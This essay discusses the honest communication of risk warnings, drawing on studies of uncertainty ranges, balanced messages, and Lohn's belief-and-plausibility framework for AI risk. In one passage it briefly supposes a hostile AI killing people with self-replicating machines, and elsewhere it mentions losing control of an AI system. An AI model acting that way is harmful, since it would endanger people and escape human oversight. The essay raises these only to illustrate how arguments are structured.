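In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John argued that openness can destroy trust that scientists deserve, because many people have a mistaken idea of how science works and take normal practice for misconduct when they see it. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, recounts one of John's examples, the emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia that became public in 2009. Many readers thought the emails showed researchers leaving out inconvenient data and keeping certain authors out of journals. According to Watson, the researchers were behaving normally, and outsiders misunderstood the details.

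The example doesn't clearly favour concealment, because the scientists expected these emails to stay private. A British inquiry in 2010 found no reason to doubt their honesty but criticised them for not being open enough. If they had explained earlier how they chose their data, the emails might have seemed less secretive.

John's argument is still why the disclosure condition refers to good grounds for distrust. A practice can be legitimate if readers would object to it only because they misunderstand it. This exception is the weakest part of the test, since any author can claim that readers wouldn't understand. An author who relies on it should describe the practice in the full version of the argument, where critics who know the field can judge it.

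Researchers can also be open without publishing everything. In the mathematics magazine Plus, the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommends what the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls "intelligent transparency", which means giving people information they can find, understand, use and check. A page on how the researchers selected their data could meet that standard, but ten thousand emails do not.

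Watson also warns that people can fake any sign of trustworthiness, including humility and openness. That is a good reason not to trust authors merely because they sound open. The warning applies less to openness that gives critics something to check, such as naming a weak step in the argument or making a prediction with a date.

### What candour costs

Authors often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them their readers' trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In one of them, some people read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Pooling all four experiments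 gave these changes in trust, in standard deviations:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Adding a range to a figure had no detectable effect on trust in its source. In a further experiment with about 1,500 readers on the live *BBC News* website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain but had no clear effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

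A small loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because a number with a wide margin of error deserves less confidence. But readers mostly reacted to whether the text expressed uncertainty, and hardly to how much. Making the range half or twice as wide did not clearly change how uncertain the number seemed. Authors can't assume that readers will notice whether a range is narrow or very wide, so they should say which it is in words.

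Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care for COVID-19. The results were similar. In a second study, with 2,309 British participants, ranges around a forecast of daily deaths did not clearly reduce trust either. Admitting uncertainty didn't increase trust in either study, so authors shouldn't expect it to. None of these experiments tested a range like the one in Carlsmith's report, which runs from about 1 to about 40 percent for an event that has never happened.

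A different drawback of following all five of Blastland's rules at once is that the text can be less persuasive. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Claudia Schneider and colleagues gave 1,034 British adults either a persuasive text about building a nuclear power station, adapted from government documents, or a balanced one. Readers rated the balanced information slightly more trustworthy (4.92 out of 7, compared with 4.70), but those who read the persuasive text were more willing to support the power station. The researchers had asked beforehand how people viewed nuclear power in general, but not whether they supported a new power station, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both.

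In a similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, the two texts had equal effects on trust and on people's intention to get vaccinated. People who already doubted the vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text more and argued with it less in their heads. Those are the readers a warning most needs to reach. But the effects were small, and the experiments used only texts in favour of vaccines and nuclear power, so they can't show whether balance helps the side that is right.

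*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) shows the conflict between trust and immediate success more clearly. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

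Health authorities have to address the same public in the next epidemic, so they have good reason to accept a short-term loss from being candid if it preserves trust. Someone who expects to issue only one warning gains less from lasting trust. Self-interest therefore can't be the whole argument for candour, and readers should consider whether an author will still be around to answer for a mistake.

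Authors can also write a two-sided message, which discusses objections to its claims. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues report that people generally find balanced messages more trustworthy than one-sided ones. Meta-analyses, including O'Keefe's from 1999, found that two-sided messages tend to persuade slightly better than one-sided ones if they answer the objections, and slightly worse if they don't. The AI Impacts poll fits this pattern, since unanswered counterarguments led more people to lower their estimates than to raise them.

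Answering objections meets the soundness condition because a sound argument is more likely to have good answers. But when authors choose the objections, they can impress readers who don't know the field by answering six weak ones and omitting the serious one. Letting an informed opponent choose the objections solves this problem. Including an objection the author can't answer will lose the argument some support, but readers who become less confident for that reason are responding correctly.

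### Short versions and weak steps

A short summary backed by the full case is legitimate if it gives the same conclusion and probability as the full case, along with the main doubt. Brevity needn't make the case less convincing, since an AI that kept its replies short was at least as persuasive about conspiracy theories as one that didn't. Each claim in the summary should also cite the pages that support it. These references help sound arguments more than weak ones, because a reader or hired specialist who checks a few will find more problems in a careless report.

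An easy summary can still make readers overestimate their ability to judge the argument, so a good one also identifies the steps on which they would need a specialist's opinion.

Writing for a mixed audience is harder. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo describe an expert who would seem inconsistent if they issued more than one message. A complex, accurate message will lose readers who can't follow it, and a simple, inaccurate one will put off those who notice the mistakes. Their example is advice on face masks, which Spain and Italy required even outdoors and Britain required only indoors.

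A rule can be simple without relying on a false claim. A government can tell people to wear masks everywhere and explain that it chose a broad rule because it would be easier to follow, but it shouldn't say that a mask protects someone walking alone in a field. Similarly, a short warning about AI or a new virus may recommend more caution than each separate danger requires, but it shouldn't describe the evidence as stronger than it is.

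An author can best help a hurried reader by identifying the argument's weakest step. An aide who reads six random pages of a hundred-page report has a 6 percent chance of seeing the page with the worst flaw. If the author lists the ten pages that seem least secure, and there is an even chance that the flaw is on one of them, an aide who reads six of those ten at random has a 30 percent chance of seeing it.

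A dishonest author could claim that the weakest step in their argument is one that looks weak but has a strong defence. Readers can guard against this by also asking a critic to name the weakest step, and starting with the critic's choice if the two differ. Honest authors can also misjudge where their argument is weakest, so naming the weakest step helps only as much as they understand their own argument.

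### Numbers and dates

Assigning probabilities to numbered premises makes it easy for a critic to say which step is wrong and by how much, but it also makes guesses look like measurements. The practice is legitimate if the author identifies which figures are subjective, as Schneider advised, and shows how the overall probability changes under other reasonable assumptions. It is especially important to show the result of listing the steps that must go right to prevent a catastrophe instead of those that must go wrong to cause one, because presenting only the more convenient calculation would be hard to justify.

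Dated predictions pass the soundness condition because false arguments should produce more failed predictions. Authors have to publish the whole list in advance, since someone who makes fifty predictions can later mention only the ten that came true. The predictions should also concern the step in dispute. Simon, the economist who misquoted Schneider, offered to bet that any trend in material human welfare would improve. Schneider and the biologist Paul Ehrlich named 15 environmental trends they expected to get worse. Simon refused, saying he did not offer to bet on physical conditions such as the ozone layer.

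Both sides were willing to bet, but on different steps of the argument. The ozone layer could become thinner while people grew richer and healthier, so each side could have won its own bet without refuting the other. A prediction is useful when the two sides give it clearly different probabilities.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can hide how much an expert doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends also reporting belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

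Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Someone who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would put the probability at 1/3.

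For AI risk, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk could have had the same belief despite their very different probabilities:

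| | Certainty of catastrophe (belief) | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

These shares are hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for them. If they were right, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. An author who wanted to persuade the skeptics would then have to explain why their reasons for reassurance were weak.

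Presenting only a risk's plausibility fails the soundness condition, because a claim that nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 100 percent, however silly it is. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to more aggressive policy, but anyone with an untested fear could cite the same numbers. Presenting only belief has the opposite fault, because a danger that nobody has studied gets the same number as one that experts have ruled out.

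The two figures also cannot replace probability. An office deciding whether a precaution is worth taking needs to know how likely the harm is, and a range from 0.05 to 99.85 percent is almost no help. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

The methods for combining experts' answers also allow manipulation. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they don't know what to believe about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming. Reporting the experts' separate answers to the two extra questions avoids the problem and passes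 the test.

### Stories, signatures and messengers

A vivid scenario fails the soundness condition if it replaces the argument, because a good writer can make almost any disaster seem likely. It can be legitimate as an illustration. Some readers need an example to understand what "losing control of an AI system" would involve, and specific events give critics claims to dispute. The author should say that the scenario is one of many possibilities and give a rough probability for it. An author who thinks the exact story has less than a 1 percent chance of happening but prefers not to say so is relying on readers to overestimate it.

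Lists of eminent signatories have a similar weakness. Watson repeats the story of the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea that Shell planned to sink in 1995. Environmental groups, supported by academics, opposed the plan, and Shell dismantled the installation on land instead. Later analysis, which all parties accepted, found that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

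A list of signatories is more informative if its organisers say how many people they asked and what the signatories had read. Organisers shouldn't rely on the number of signatures if they would be embarrassed to publish how many people refused, because a hundred signatures from 200 invitations are much better evidence than a hundred from 10,000.

Choosing a messenger who resembles the audience works because people tend to listen to those like themselves, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo note. It works equally well for both sides of a dispute, since either side, if it has the money, can find a farmer to address farmers. Telling the audience about the choice may do no harm, but it doesn't make the farmer's opinion better evidence. The practice is more defensible when the messenger only explains, in language the audience knows, a case that others can check.

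An author can give skeptics good evidence by asking someone they trust to examine the argument and promising to publish the verdict whatever it is. This promise is risky for an author whose argument is unsound. Richard Muller's temperature record was persuasive because outsiders could believe that he, a known doubter, would have announced a different result if he had found one.

### Leaving out the strangest claims

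Campaigners often advise authors to omit whatever sounds most like science fiction. This is legitimate only if the conclusion doesn't depend on the omitted material. Suppose an author believes that a hostile AI would probably kill people with self-replicating microscopic machines, but the argument requires only that such an AI could find some effective method. The author can leave the machines out of the summary and could explain the omission without embarrassment.

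Leaving a claim out of the summary is not legitimate if the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the case for spending a billion dollars depends on counting trillions of people who might live in the distant future, but the summary mentions only people alive today. Readers would then think they were agreeing to a different argument from the one the author relies on. Such omissions help unsound arguments most, because an unsound argument often fails at its strangest premise.

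Readers can learn something about an author's judgement even from an unnecessary claim. Under Anderson's checklist, sources who promote crank theories on other subjects get less credit, and a reader can't apply this test to opinions the author has hidden. So the full version should include any unusual views that influenced the author's estimates, but the summary can leave out those the conclusion doesn't need.

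### What a fair skeptic owes in return

An author who marks the weakest step in an argument gives opponents something to quote, and Simon's treatment of Schneider shows how they might use it. If critics repeat the admission and ignore the reply, authors will learn to leave such admissions out, and careful skeptics will lose the information they most need. A skeptic who quotes a concession should also report what the author concluded in spite of it.

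Skeptics should say whether they have read the argument. Declining to read it is often reasonable, and an aide who returns a report with the note "we didn't have time for this" treats its author fairly. Calling an unread argument refuted is unfair to the author and misleads other people, who may count the verdict as independent evidence.

Someone who has read a risk argument and publicly rejects it should explain why. The most useful way is to name the step that fails and give a different figure for it. If a skeptic says "I would put your 40 percent at 4 percent, because companies won't deploy systems they can't control", Carlsmith knows what to investigate, whereas "this is speculation" could apply to any argument about the future. A skeptic may also reject an argument without finding the faulty step, on the grounds that similar arguments have usually failed, but should then say which past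 arguments count as similar and how many of them turned out to be right.

A fair skeptic also says in advance what evidence would change their mind, and by how much. It should be evidence that could appear before the harm does, because a warning can't persuade someone who will be convinced only by the catastrophe. The change may reasonably be small, as it would have been for the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration. But a skeptic who names the evidence beforehand can't easily dismiss it when it arrives, and others can check whether they changed their mind as promised.

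The two conditions also apply to skeptics' methods. Ridiculing people who give warnings, or listing old predictions of doom that failed without mentioning those that came true, would work equally well against a sound warning. Reassuring arguments also need checking. A skeptic who demanded proof of every alarming number about COVID-19 should also have questioned the infection rate behind Ioannidis's low estimate of deaths.

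A skeptical private reader with no influence over the decision owes an author almost nothing. But a legislator who blocks a precaution, or a scientist who tells the public not to worry, is asking other people to bear the consequences of a mistake, and should explain their reasoning in enough detail for those people to check it.
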